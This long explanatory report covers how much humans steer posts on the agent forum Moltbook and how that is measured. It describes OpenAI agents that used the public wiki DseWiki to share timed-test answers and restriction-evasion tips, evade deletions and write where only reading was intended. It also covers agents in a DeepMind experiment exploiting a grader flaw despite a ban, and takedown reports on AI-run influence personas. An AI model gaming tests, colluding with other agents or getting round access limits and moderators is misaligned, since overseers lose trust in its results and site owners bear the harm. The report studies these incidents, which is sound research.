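People also joined in, openly or under cover. BGR reports that *Wired* reporter Reece Rogers posted as an agent called ReeceMolty. The security professional quoted on Slashdot wrote that the agents "didn't seem to notice a human among them". Attempts at real conversation met with silence or spam, so this is a weak test of whether agents can recognise a person.

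Many posts are partly a person's work and partly an agent's. A journalist working on The Star's *What do AI chatbots discuss among themselves?* (2026) told an agent to read the forum and then ask other bots how they used it. The journalist chose the subject and the agent wrote the posts. The researcher Harlan Stewart, quoted in Fortune (2026), also describes an AI writing the text while a person guides the topic. Zenity noted that an owner can also dictate a post word for word and the agent will publish it.

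Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* shows how hard it can be to tell whether a human prompted even a single post. An agent called Emma told a story that seemed to predate the software it ran on. The blogger Scott Alexander found a matching eight-month-old Reddit comment by the agent's owner, which also mentioned an assistant named Emma. The events may well have been real, but Alexander couldn't tell whether the agent had somehow kept a record of them or the owner had suggested the post.

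OpenClaw's timer wakes agents without a new prompt. Cobus Greyling, of the software company Kore.ai, therefore goes too far when he says that nothing on the site happens without explicit human direction, in an MIT Technology Review article quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026). Platformer reported that when Alexander connected an agent to the forum, its posts read much like everyone else's. This suggests that models wrote much of the text, but it doesn't show who chose the subjects.

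### A test to keep people out

In February 2026 Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model and awkward for a person. According to the instructions for the test agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, an agent that tries to post may receive a short arithmetic problem written in words, with stray symbols scattered through the text. It has to find the two numbers, solve the problem and send back the answer within five minutes. Ten failures lead to a suspension.

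A person can paste the puzzle into a chatbot and copy out the answer, or write a script that does so automatically. Five minutes may even be enough to solve it by hand. The larger weakness is that an owner doesn't need to cheat, because they can dictate a post to a real agent, which then solves the puzzle itself. A correct answer shows at most that a model helped with the posting, not who decided what to post.

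Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *aCAPTCHA*, examined five other reverse tests and found that short scripts could solve most of them without a language model. A simple program that forwards each question to a model would pass all five. They propose a test with several linked steps and a tight time limit that requires the test-taker to act, reason and remember earlier steps faster than a person can. A simple script would be less likely to pass this test, but they simulated the human test-takers instead of recruiting any, and the test wouldn't stop an owner from telling a capable agent what to write.

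### Posting rhythm

Li used posting times to try to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting. Moltbook's instructions at the time had agents check the site at intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post on a regular schedule. Prompting by a person would make the timing irregular.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. If an agent's gaps are 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 0.8, so the coefficient is about 0.2. With gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 14.5 hours, the average is still 4, but the standard deviation is 7, so the coefficient is 1.75. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

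Only 9,838 agents, or 18%, had the five posts needed for a result. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that regular checks lead to regular posts, because OpenClaw agents decide at each check whether to post. If an agent checks on a perfect schedule and posts with probability p each time, independently of its earlier choices, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − p) in the long run.

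| Chance of posting at each check | Coefficient | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.32 | Autonomous |
| 75% | 0.50 | Borderline |
| 50% | 0.71 | Unclear |
| 10% | 0.95 | Unclear |

An unprompted agent therefore has to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous. If its computer is off at night, or it posts more on some days than others, it can easily end up above 1.0. The opposite error can happen just as easily, since a spammer's script on a fixed timer looks autonomous. Li found that 64% of the posts in one token-minting group came from "autonomous" accounts.

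The main support for the classification comes from a shutdown after the database leak, when Moltbook went offline and all owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that agents run by people came back first. But Li states elsewhere in the paper that scheduled agents resumed before people did, and that the share of autonomous accounts rose to 47.9% just after the restart.

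The shutdown may explain both results. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, but one of its 20 gaps is the 44 hours that Li says the site was offline. Its average gap is then 6 hours and the standard deviation is 8.9, so its coefficient of variation is 1.5 and it counts as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap. If that gap was left in, accounts that returned quickly would look irregular because they had posted before the shutdown. A window that starts after the restart excludes the gap, so more accounts would look autonomous.

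Li had no posts known to be written by an agent alone or at a person's request, so Li couldn't check whether the labels were right. The labels were also unrelated to promotional language and to the kind of account that owned the agent. Li argues that the three measure different aspects of human involvement, but they would also be unrelated if the timing measure didn't detect human involvement at all. Li finished the paper in less than three weeks and warns that it may contain errors. One error is the length given for the shutdown, since the start and end times in the methods section are almost 68 hours apart.

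Daily rhythms don't settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues saw more activity during American and European working hours and concluded that people were running most agents interactively. *The Lobster Tank* found no daily rhythm over a longer period, although the busiest hour had about 49% more posts than the quietest. Even a clear rhythm would be ambiguous, because an agent on a laptop may stop when its owner closes the lid.

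### Where the viral themes came from

Li also traced each of six themes that had made headlines to the first post containing certain keywords, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
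| Crypto tokens | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but only four of the accounts that started the themes had enough posts to classify. Since 15.3% of classified agents counted as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous agents about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

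Keywords can also misidentify who started a theme. The first "consciousness" post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, so its author may not have started the discussion of machine consciousness. A theme's decline after the restart is not clear evidence that people were behind it, because every theme declined, including the phrase that came from the site's own instructions.

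The evidence is stronger that people were behind some of the viral material. Li cites work by Stewart that traced several famous screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that had never been on Moltbook. Platformer reported that many of the most popular posts on X about the forum were fake.

Timing works better for finding accounts that act together. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those in Li's initial data. Nearly all those with a usable timestamp were from 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were usually 12 seconds apart. Three of the four also wrote three of the "attack" posts with the giant scores. Independent agents would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, though Li couldn't rule out more than one operator.

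Other signs of shared control are weaker. Zhang and colleagues flagged 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, for duplicate posts, matching hours, numbered names or replies to themselves. The 141 accounts named "coalition_node_" plus a number surely had a common source. Self-replies are weaker evidence, because an agent may have no memory of writing the original post.

### Which claims survive

Some early researchers assumed that no humans were posting on Moltbook, which isn't a safe assumption. Li, Li and Zhou described the platform as having no human users in the interaction loop, and Manik and Wang said that their data contained no human-written content.

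Human involvement most weakens claims that agents spontaneously founded a religion or turned against people, because one owner with an idea is enough to start either. Claims about how agents write are less affected, since a model usually chooses the words even when a person has chosen the topic. The low rate of mutual contact also seems reliable. Li calculated it with and without the four mass commenters and got almost the same result, although many smaller scripts remained in the data.

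Hidden people and scripts can also make agents look less impressionable than they are. Other accounts' posts won't influence a script that repeats the same advertisement all day or an agent whose owner dictates every word. Including many such accounts would pull the average effect towards zero, so the failure to find lasting influence on Moltbook is weaker evidence against such influence than it first appears. This problem affects Zenity's test less because Zenity counted visits and didn't need to know who had written the rest of the forum.

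## DseWiki: OpenAI agents that turned a public wiki into a message board

In May 2026, OpenAI agents began posting on DseWiki, a nearly inactive German-language wiki for software developers. They used it to pass one another answers to a timed test, apparently without anyone telling them to cooperate. Nobody had prepared the site for them, whereas Schlicht built Moltbook for agents, and people often chose what the agents there posted.

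Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the discovery on 4 September. They could read the agents' posts, but not the reasoning the models wrote before acting, which only OpenAI has, so they had to infer that the agents were OpenAI's. The company later confirmed this inference, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

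### From test edits to a sudden stop

Each agent had to look up statistics on the web, such as wages in a US state, and answer a series of questions. The first round left plenty of time, but *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists later deadlines that shrank from 65 seconds to 13. According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the instructions did not mention other agents. Each session ended within an hour, and the agents shared no memory.

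The researchers don't know whether the task was for training or testing. Ars Technica said it was probably a test of hacking ability, but that is hard to reconcile with all the posts about official statistics. OpenAI intended the agents only to read the web, but DseWiki's software, about 25 years old, let them save text.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates. On 11 May, agents made test edits on another wiki's practice page, and on 24 May they began posting lists of links on DseWiki. A moderator cleaned up on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, and stopped on 22 June. Some accounts give July as the end because of a final flurry on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

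The published totals differ mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts | All six wikis in the original findings |
| About 17,000 posts | DseWiki alone |
| More than 15,000 edits | DseWiki alone, as first reported by Reuters |
| 14,666 edits | The data the researchers published |
| 13,403 edits | The part of that data from DseWiki |

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives a figure of 17,000, which is consistent with "more than 15,000". The published data may be smaller partly because some deleted pages could not be recovered. Ars Technica attributes all 18,000 posts to DseWiki, which is slightly too many.

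The agents signed their posts with about 3,700 names, or roughly five posts per name. This isn't a count of agents, since they made up the names and one agent could use several. They created about 4,584 pages, while DseWiki's front page lists 2,640 pages built up since 2001.

### How strangers came to cooperate

The test gave later groups of agents the same questions as earlier ones. This flaw made cooperation useful, because one agent could leave an answer on the wiki that a later agent needed.

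Some agents asked others which questions were coming. One listed the states it had been asked about so far and added, "If you are ahead on the same sequence, please append later states here." Knowing the next question would help even without the answer, because an agent could look up the figure before the timer started.

Other agents shared information with each other. On 16 June, an agent signing itself GrocerySequenceAgentApr27 posted a sequence of states (Georgia, Arkansas, Nevada), a 17-second deadline and the answer for Nevada, 20,369. A second agent, AgentProbeAssistantX2027, then reported that it had also been asked about Nevada, with 30 seconds to reply, and had "answered 20,369 instantly".

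Agents also corrected earlier notes. One had measured its session's length by sending regular signals to an outside counter, then published a correction because it had started the count late. Another warned that the fifth round was probably the last and that the session would end as soon as the agent answered. It advised later agents to post the result on the wiki before answering the question.

An agent's reason for reading such a page is clear, but its reason for writing one is less obvious, since its own session was about to end and the note could only help others. According to noze's account, agents wrote these notes because human writing is full of cooperation, and because cooperation was the most productive strategy under time pressure. But that strategy was productive for the group, and the writer gained nothing from it.

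A simpler explanation is that an agent opened a page full of notes and continued the pattern, as Dube and colleagues think agents do on Moltbook. That can't explain the first notes. If OpenAI was training the agents at the time, the training may also have reinforced the habit of leaving notes. Training that rewards a good score tends to strengthen everything the successful agent did, including actions that didn't improve its score. An agent that read the wiki, answered correctly and also left a note would then become more likely to do all three.

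In July, other OpenAI agents also used an internal message board to coordinate while they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident.

### Why they chose the same wiki

DseWiki was not an obvious meeting place, since it had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, but noze explains the choice with Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, from his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Two people who have to meet in a city but can't talk will each go where they expect the other to go, perhaps the main railway station. Copies of one language model may not even need to think about each other. They had the same training and faced the same problem, so they tended to make the same choice.

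The agents also had fewer options than it seems, because very few sites accept text from a visitor who can only read. When the researchers later asked Kimi K3, a model from another company, for forums and early wikis of this kind, its second suggestion under wikis was UseModWiki, the ancestor of the software DseWiki runs on. The agents could therefore have chosen this type of wiki because it was the obvious choice to each of them, but that doesn't explain why they settled on DseWiki in particular.

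Willison suggests that the agents learned about the site during training. If agents that used DseWiki scored better, reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, could have taught the model to use the site. Later agents would then have known about it from the start.

The timing fits this explanation a little better than it fits a focal point alone. If the agents had all found the same site obvious, they should have gathered there at once. Instead, 13 days passed between the first test edits and the first posts on DseWiki, and another 23 days before the surge. But OpenAI may simply have started more agents in mid-June. Some agents may also have found the wiki by searching for a statistic, since agents put dataset names in page titles. Agents also left posts on many other sites, which looks more like trying every site they could than heading for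 an agreed one.

OpenAI could probably tell from its own logs whether training taught the agents about DseWiki. If it did, the agents from mid-June should have gone there without searching for it.

### Relying on unknown authors

An agent reading DseWiki knew almost nothing about who wrote a note, but it risked little by using the answer. Suppose an agent with 13 seconds finds the right figure by itself one time in ten, and posted figures are right six times in ten. Copying would then yield six times as many correct answers. The models in Hussain and Nielbo's tests likewise gave way most often on short factual questions.

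The agents' names may have helped too. Soffer and colleagues found that models adopted more wrong answers from peers labelled as members of their own group, and about half the names on DseWiki suggested a link to OpenAI. It is not known whether the names affected these agents.

The Nevada posts show how a mistake could have spread. The second agent labelled the answer "CONFIRMED", but an agent that answers instantly has almost certainly copied the figure, so it confirmed only that the question had come up again. If ten agents did this in turn, the next reader would see eleven matching notes that all rest on one lookup. This trust cascade would be harmless only if the first agent had the right number or the test told later agents that their answer was wrong.

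It is unclear whether wrong answers spread. The corrections that noze quotes concern timing and procedure, so they don't show that agents caught each other's factual errors. The researchers published the posts, and most of the statistics are public, so anyone could measure the error rate of the posted figures. But the wiki doesn't show which answers the agents submitted, or how many agents looked up a figure again after reading it there.

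There is better evidence that posts changed what agents did. Some posts were about ways to get around the agents' restrictions, and noze reports that one agent said it had successfully used such a tip 14 minutes after another posted it. Nothing in the Moltbook studies connects one agent's message to another's action so directly.

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes similar behavior in one of Google DeepMind's own experiments. 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, with a message board and a shared library of accepted solutions. Their instructions forbade cheating. The agents had correctly solved 37 problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library, and 27 minutes later the agents had used it to get solutions to the other 34 accepted.

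Only 14% of the agents cheated, including 5% that hesitated first. Another 24% refused and protested, while 62% never learned of the trick. The hesitant agents had watched false proofs pass the grader and had lost problems to cheaters while working honestly. The visible success of cheating apparently persuaded them, largely regardless of who had cheated. The objectors couldn't remove false proofs from the library, so their protests didn't stop the cheating.

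Nobody can work out such percentages for DseWiki, because an agent that found the wiki, recognised it as a cheat sheet and went back to its own search would have left no post.

### A clean-up that couldn't keep pace

Many authors on DseWiki called themselves agents, which should have made it easy to tell bots from people. Lacsina reports in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that the pages looked like spam to the administrator, who began removing them.

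Spam was a sensible guess. The first posts were lists of links, the usual spam on neglected wikis, and agents replaced the front page with such lists nine times. A note about Nevada and a 17-second deadline means nothing to a reader who doesn't know about the test. Deleting the pages was also right, whoever had written them. But once they were considered spam, nobody had a particular reason to ask who was behind them.

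A moderator deleted pages by hand every evening for weeks. At the peak, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Lacsina describes five days of this. At those rates, the backlog would grow by 300 pages a day and reach 1,500 after five days, which would take another 15 days to clear even if the agents stopped posting.

The agents also reacted to the deletions. On 19 June, one noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order. It posted a warning with the address of a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", so that it would be among the last deleted.

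Blocking addresses might have worked better than deleting pages. According to noze, 98.5% of the DseWiki edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Blocking Azure would have stopped nearly all of them, at least until the agents found another route. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki from Graz, Austria, eventually put a stricter limit on the wiki, which had been open for 25 years. Since 4 September, anyone who wants to edit it has needed a password from him.

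### How outsiders found it

The researchers found the posts in late August, after they had been public for about three months. The researchers had been searching the web for traces of other agents since the Hugging Face incident. They asked Kimi K3 what kinds of software an agent with read-only access might still be able to write to, and its suggestions led them to old wikis. They had to guess where agents would go, and the agents may have done the same.

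Linking the posts to OpenAI took more work. A name such as OAIResearchMar26 proves little, because anyone can type it. The Azure addresses narrowed the possible sources but didn't identify a customer. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers also saw repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, which they considered strong evidence of a link.

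The 3,700 names are an odd case for detecting coordinated accounts. They would meet any reasonable definition of the term, since one company ran all the agents and they worked towards a common end. But the company hadn't planned the coordination and apparently didn't want it, so a search for a human organiser would have found none.

Within hours of publication, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the data to an AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a volunteer chat group called Swarmchasers, which soon counted at least 14 sites with likely agent activity. Most finds consisted of only a handful of posts. Much of the material lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers couldn't trace most of the agents to a company.

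Other counts were higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Agenten*, compares them as they stood around 10 September:

| Who counted | Sites |
|---|---|
| Reuters, from six researchers and groups | More than 10 |
| Andrew Yoon of CivAI | 18 besides DseWiki |
| Kenneth DeGraff | 21 |
| Sydney Von Arx | 23 not previously known |
| The original researchers' online list | 30, including DseWiki |

Reuters reported the number that all its sources agreed on, while the online list also included sites that volunteers had found. The list's 30 entries were 16 wikis, nine link shorteners, three text-sharing sites, a directory of software packages and a document store. One of the wikis belonged to a high-school chemistry class. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made nearly 30 edits there between May and July. On the text-sharing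 sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

The strongest evidence connecting two sites comes from a link shortener at Vanderbilt University. One of its links, dating from 2011, normally got a visit about every other day but got 54,250 on 18 June. DeGraff found 391 web addresses in the visitor records that also appeared, exactly as written, in the agents' wiki posts. Long addresses are unlikely to match by chance, so these matches are far better evidence of a common source than a similar name or phrase.

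Searching for known names and phrases finds only agents that write like the ones already caught, so it would miss any that used ordinary names or left no text. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

In a larger case, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, adds that the agents had also attacked a public note-taking tool, but that the case was not a successful hack. Wikimedia discovered the activity itself, without a warning from OpenAI.

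### The dispute over disclosure

The timing suggests that OpenAI knew about DseWiki in June. DeGraff's chronology puts the first visit from an OpenAI address on 21 June, a day before the agents stopped. The researchers infer that the company shut them down. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that officials had known for weeks before the September report, and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said the claim about its legal team was false.

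On 31 August, OpenAI answered questions from members of Congress about the Hugging Face incident. In its answers, DeGraff found only a footnote about "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", with no mention of the wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said after the story broke that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents, and promised to publish a framework. Larsen told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the wiki incident immediately.

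No American law required OpenAI to report the incident, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The European Union's AI Act does require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, within 15 days in most cases and two days in the most serious. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when.

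## Influence operations: fake accounts that answer each other

Unlike the agents on DseWiki, the fake accounts in an influence operation have an organiser, who can make them reply to each other so that strangers think they have found a real discussion. Much of what the public knows about how operators do this with language models comes from takedown reports, in which a company describes an operation it found and removed. AI companies' reports can be very detailed because operators type their plans, drafts and even staff appraisals into the chatbot.

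Fake accounts were replying to each other before the current models existed. Meta linked Spamouflage, a Chinese network, to Chinese law enforcement and called it the largest covert operation the company had ever disrupted. Michigan Public (2024) reported that some of the network's posts received replies only from its other fake accounts.

The newest reports describe larger and more varied operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers nine. In one of them, a French advertising agency called LKM Company ran about 70 fake local news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on and spread the articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, they published almost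 identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which revealed that they were connected. Few real people had responded to the articles or posts.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation whose operators pitched articles to editors under seven invented names while also generating batches of social media comments. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the comments drew few likes, views or replies. Nearly 100 of the articles, however, appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

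### Sneer Review

OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes the clearest example of a staged conversation. The operators, who wrote mostly in Chinese, used ChatGPT to produce short comments in bulk, in English and Chinese with a few in Urdu. They posted many of the comments on TikTok and X, and others on Reddit, Facebook and various websites. Typically a "main" account, often apparently created for that one post, published the first comment and a series of other accounts replied to it. ChatGPT wrote both the first comment and the replies. For one TikTok video, it also wrote the channel's name and the subtitles.

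The disguises were careless. An account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English.

The operation got its name from a campaign against *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of hostile comments about the game, then a long article that claimed there was a widespread backlash and used the fake comments as evidence. They also posted a video with a false sexual allegation against the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch, and generated hundreds of comments to make it look as though the video had caused a stir. In a third set of comments, some praised the closure of the American aid agency USAID and others criticised it.

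OpenAI says it detected accounts that were generating posts in bulk, but doesn't explain what first drew its attention. It learned more from the users' other requests, including one for a performance review that described how they had set up and run the operation. One user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

OpenAI gives no total for the number of fake accounts, and its figures for engagement are hard to interpret:

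| Where | Engagement |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Two fake news pages, no followers |
| Reddit | 44 upvotes for one post; two others blocked or removed |
| TikTok | 25,000 likes for two videos together |
| X | About 10,000 views for a typical post by the main account |

OpenAI warns that the TikTok and X figures may be inflated because the network wrote many of the comments. But the likes probably didn't come from the commenting accounts. An account can like a video only once, so the network would have needed at least 12,500 accounts to produce 25,000 likes on two videos, and OpenAI mentions only hundreds of comments. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the likes came from real people or from another source, such as a company that sells them.

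### A model that manages the accounts

In Sneer Review, ChatGPT wrote the text, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the model chose where to post it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operation that delegated more work to AI. A commercial operator that sold political influence to clients in several countries used Claude to manage more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook.

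The operator gave each account a persona with its own political leanings. According to the AI Incident Database, the operation stored these details as structured, software-readable data to keep each persona consistent across platforms. Claude then assessed other users' posts and decided whether a given persona should like, share, comment on or ignore each one, depending on what the client wanted. Claude also wrote the comments in a suitable language, sometimes with a joke or some sarcasm. It wrote prompts for image generators too, and evaluated the resulting pictures.

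This resembles a Moltbook agent's reading cycle, except that the persona is deceptive and a client has chosen the goal.

Anthropic says the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones. This figure measures the bots' activity rather than their audience, since a comment under a stranger's post counts as engagement whether or not the stranger reads it. With about 100 personas, 20,000 real accounts would mean 200 each, which software can manage in a few days. Anthropic doesn't report how many real users answered, and says that no content went viral. The operator apparently wasn't trying to go viral and preferred personas that promoted moderate views over a long period.

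Anthropic found the operation from how people were using Claude rather than from activity on X or Facebook. It used tools that summarise large numbers of conversations so analysts can spot patterns of misuse, and classifiers that check individual requests and answers.

Anthropic's account contains no evidence that the personas replied to one another, but they could have done so without any change to the system. A model given a post and a client's goal can choose a response without being told whether the post came from a voter, another persona in the network or somebody else's bot.

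### Whom the conversation is for

An operator has no reason to persuade its own accounts, so it must stage exchanges between them for someone else to see. OpenAI thinks the replies in Sneer Review were meant to create a false impression of organic engagement, which means the audience was people scrolling past. A reader who sees a complaint with ten sympathetic replies may think eleven different people share it.

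The replies may also be meant to influence the platform's ranking system. Many feeds, including the one in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, favour posts that are already getting attention, so fake activity could bring in real viewers. Some operators clearly care about view counts. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for the Malaysian prime minister's account.

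Fake activity can fail to attract a real audience. Operation "High Five", another of the cases OpenAI published in June 2025, posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook. Most got no likes, replies or shares, and OpenAI found none with more than single-digit counts. On TikTok, the comments clustered around five channels the operation ran itself.

The operator's boss is a less obvious audience for these replies. The Sneer Review team wrote a performance review, and the Malaysian platform had dashboards that tracked likes and views for each target. The Russian half of OpenAI's October 2026 report is mostly about staff who used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Someone in that position can report 300 replies even if they all came from fake accounts. This may be part of why operators keep using a method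 that so rarely reaches anyone, although no report demonstrates this.

Fake accounts could also mislead other people's agents. Language models tend to give way when many accounts seem to agree, so an agent that summarises a thread for its owner might report one operator's comments as public opinion. This risk is plausible, but the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic so far don't describe any operator who targeted agents.

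### The Breakout Scale

Both companies grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator, devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale has six categories and measures how far a message has travelled from the accounts that started it, not whether anyone believed it.

The examples in the table come from Anthropic's 2026 report and from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), which gives OpenAI's latest grades.

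| Category | How far the message spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Political posts in Kenya, generated in batches of 50 |
| 2 | Several platforms without spreading further on them, or several communities on one platform | LKM's news sites and X accounts; the Iranian comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | A campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates against the Muslim Brotherhood |
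| 4 | Mainstream media | Pro-Russian stories on a radio station in the Central African Republic; the Iranian articles |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent figures | A Russian hoax in Peru |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

OpenAI put Sneer Review at the low end of Category 3, assuming the likes and views were real. If most were fake, it belongs in Category 2, because it was active on several platforms but hardly spread beyond its own accounts. Anthropic didn't grade the network of 100 personas. That network fits Category 2, because it was on two platforms and there is no evidence that real users passed its messages on. It would move up to Category 3 if several communities on both X and Facebook had taken up its comments.

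The Russian hoax hardly needed fake accounts, yet it is the only operation OpenAI has ever placed in Category 5. High Five, with its thousands of comments, was rated lower. The Russian operators said they had sent schools in Lima a forged email from the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) confirms that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

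OpenAI says that across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The pattern is probably real, but the scale exaggerates it, because any operation that gets into mainstream media is Category 4 by definition, however few people read the article. The quality of the outlets also varied. One of the Iranian personas posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. NPR cites a better example from NBC News, which found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor.

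The grades are also not fully consistent. Anthropic put the Malaysian platform in Category 2 because it was on several platforms but hadn't reached real communities. It put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category 3, although it had found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them. By the scale's definitions, the Bangladesh operation seems to belong in Category 2 as well.

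A grade can also rest on little evidence. In 2024, OpenAI gave a Russian operation called "Stop News" a Category 3 grade, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with other organisations. The following year, OpenAI found that the main X account of the operation's African news brand had 172 followers, and none of its posts seemed to have been retweeted more than four times. Its YouTube channel showed about 255,000 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared the videos or cited them.

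### Only the operations that got caught

From the start, takedown reports have found little real engagement. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in May 2024, scored above 2, as Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) noted. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned against reading too much into that report in GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. A report can cover only operations that somebody caught, and the successful ones may be better at hiding.

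A company's reports can understate or overstate how often influence operations succeed, depending on which operations are easier to catch. Suppose there are 100 operations, of which 10 reach a large audience. If the company catches 45 of the 90 failures but only 2 of the 10 successes, the success rate in its reports will be 2 in 47, or about 4%, when the true rate is 10%. But successful operations also attract attention from journalists and platforms. If the company catches 8 of the 10 successes and the same 45 failures, the reported rate will be 8 in 53, or about 15%.

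Published reports can miss careful operators, who can avoid American AI companies altogether by running a model on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The effort used both ChatGPT and local models, and OpenAI could see only the part that passed through ChatGPT. But Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel cases for publication, so published operations should be more impressive than average.

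The low figures for Sneer Review and LKM may also be due more to early takedowns than to the weakness of fake conversations. OpenAI describes Sneer Review as being in its infancy when it banned the accounts, and Anthropic says it stopped LKM before the network could build an audience. An operation shut down in its first months will have few followers whether or not its method works. Early takedown can't explain the case of Spamouflage, whose accounts were still talking among themselves after years of operation.

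The companies also have their own interests. A finding of little impact suits the company whose product the operators used. In June 2026, OpenAI reported on Chinese-linked accounts that were stirring up opposition to data centers in the United States while it was trying to finance and build them. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI was therefore not a neutral party, but added that the report didn't blame foreign propaganda for American opposition and gave the campaigns low grades of 1 and 2. A company can influence the public record more easily by publishing nothing, as OpenAI did about DseWiki until outside researchers found the posts.

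Comparisons within one operation avoid some of these difficulties. The Iranian articles and comments had the same operator and the same AI tool, and OpenAI exposed them at the same time. The way operations get caught therefore can't easily explain why the comments failed while the articles succeeded. This comparison is better evidence that mass commenting is a weak method than any number of low grades for separate operations.

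### Measurements from outside

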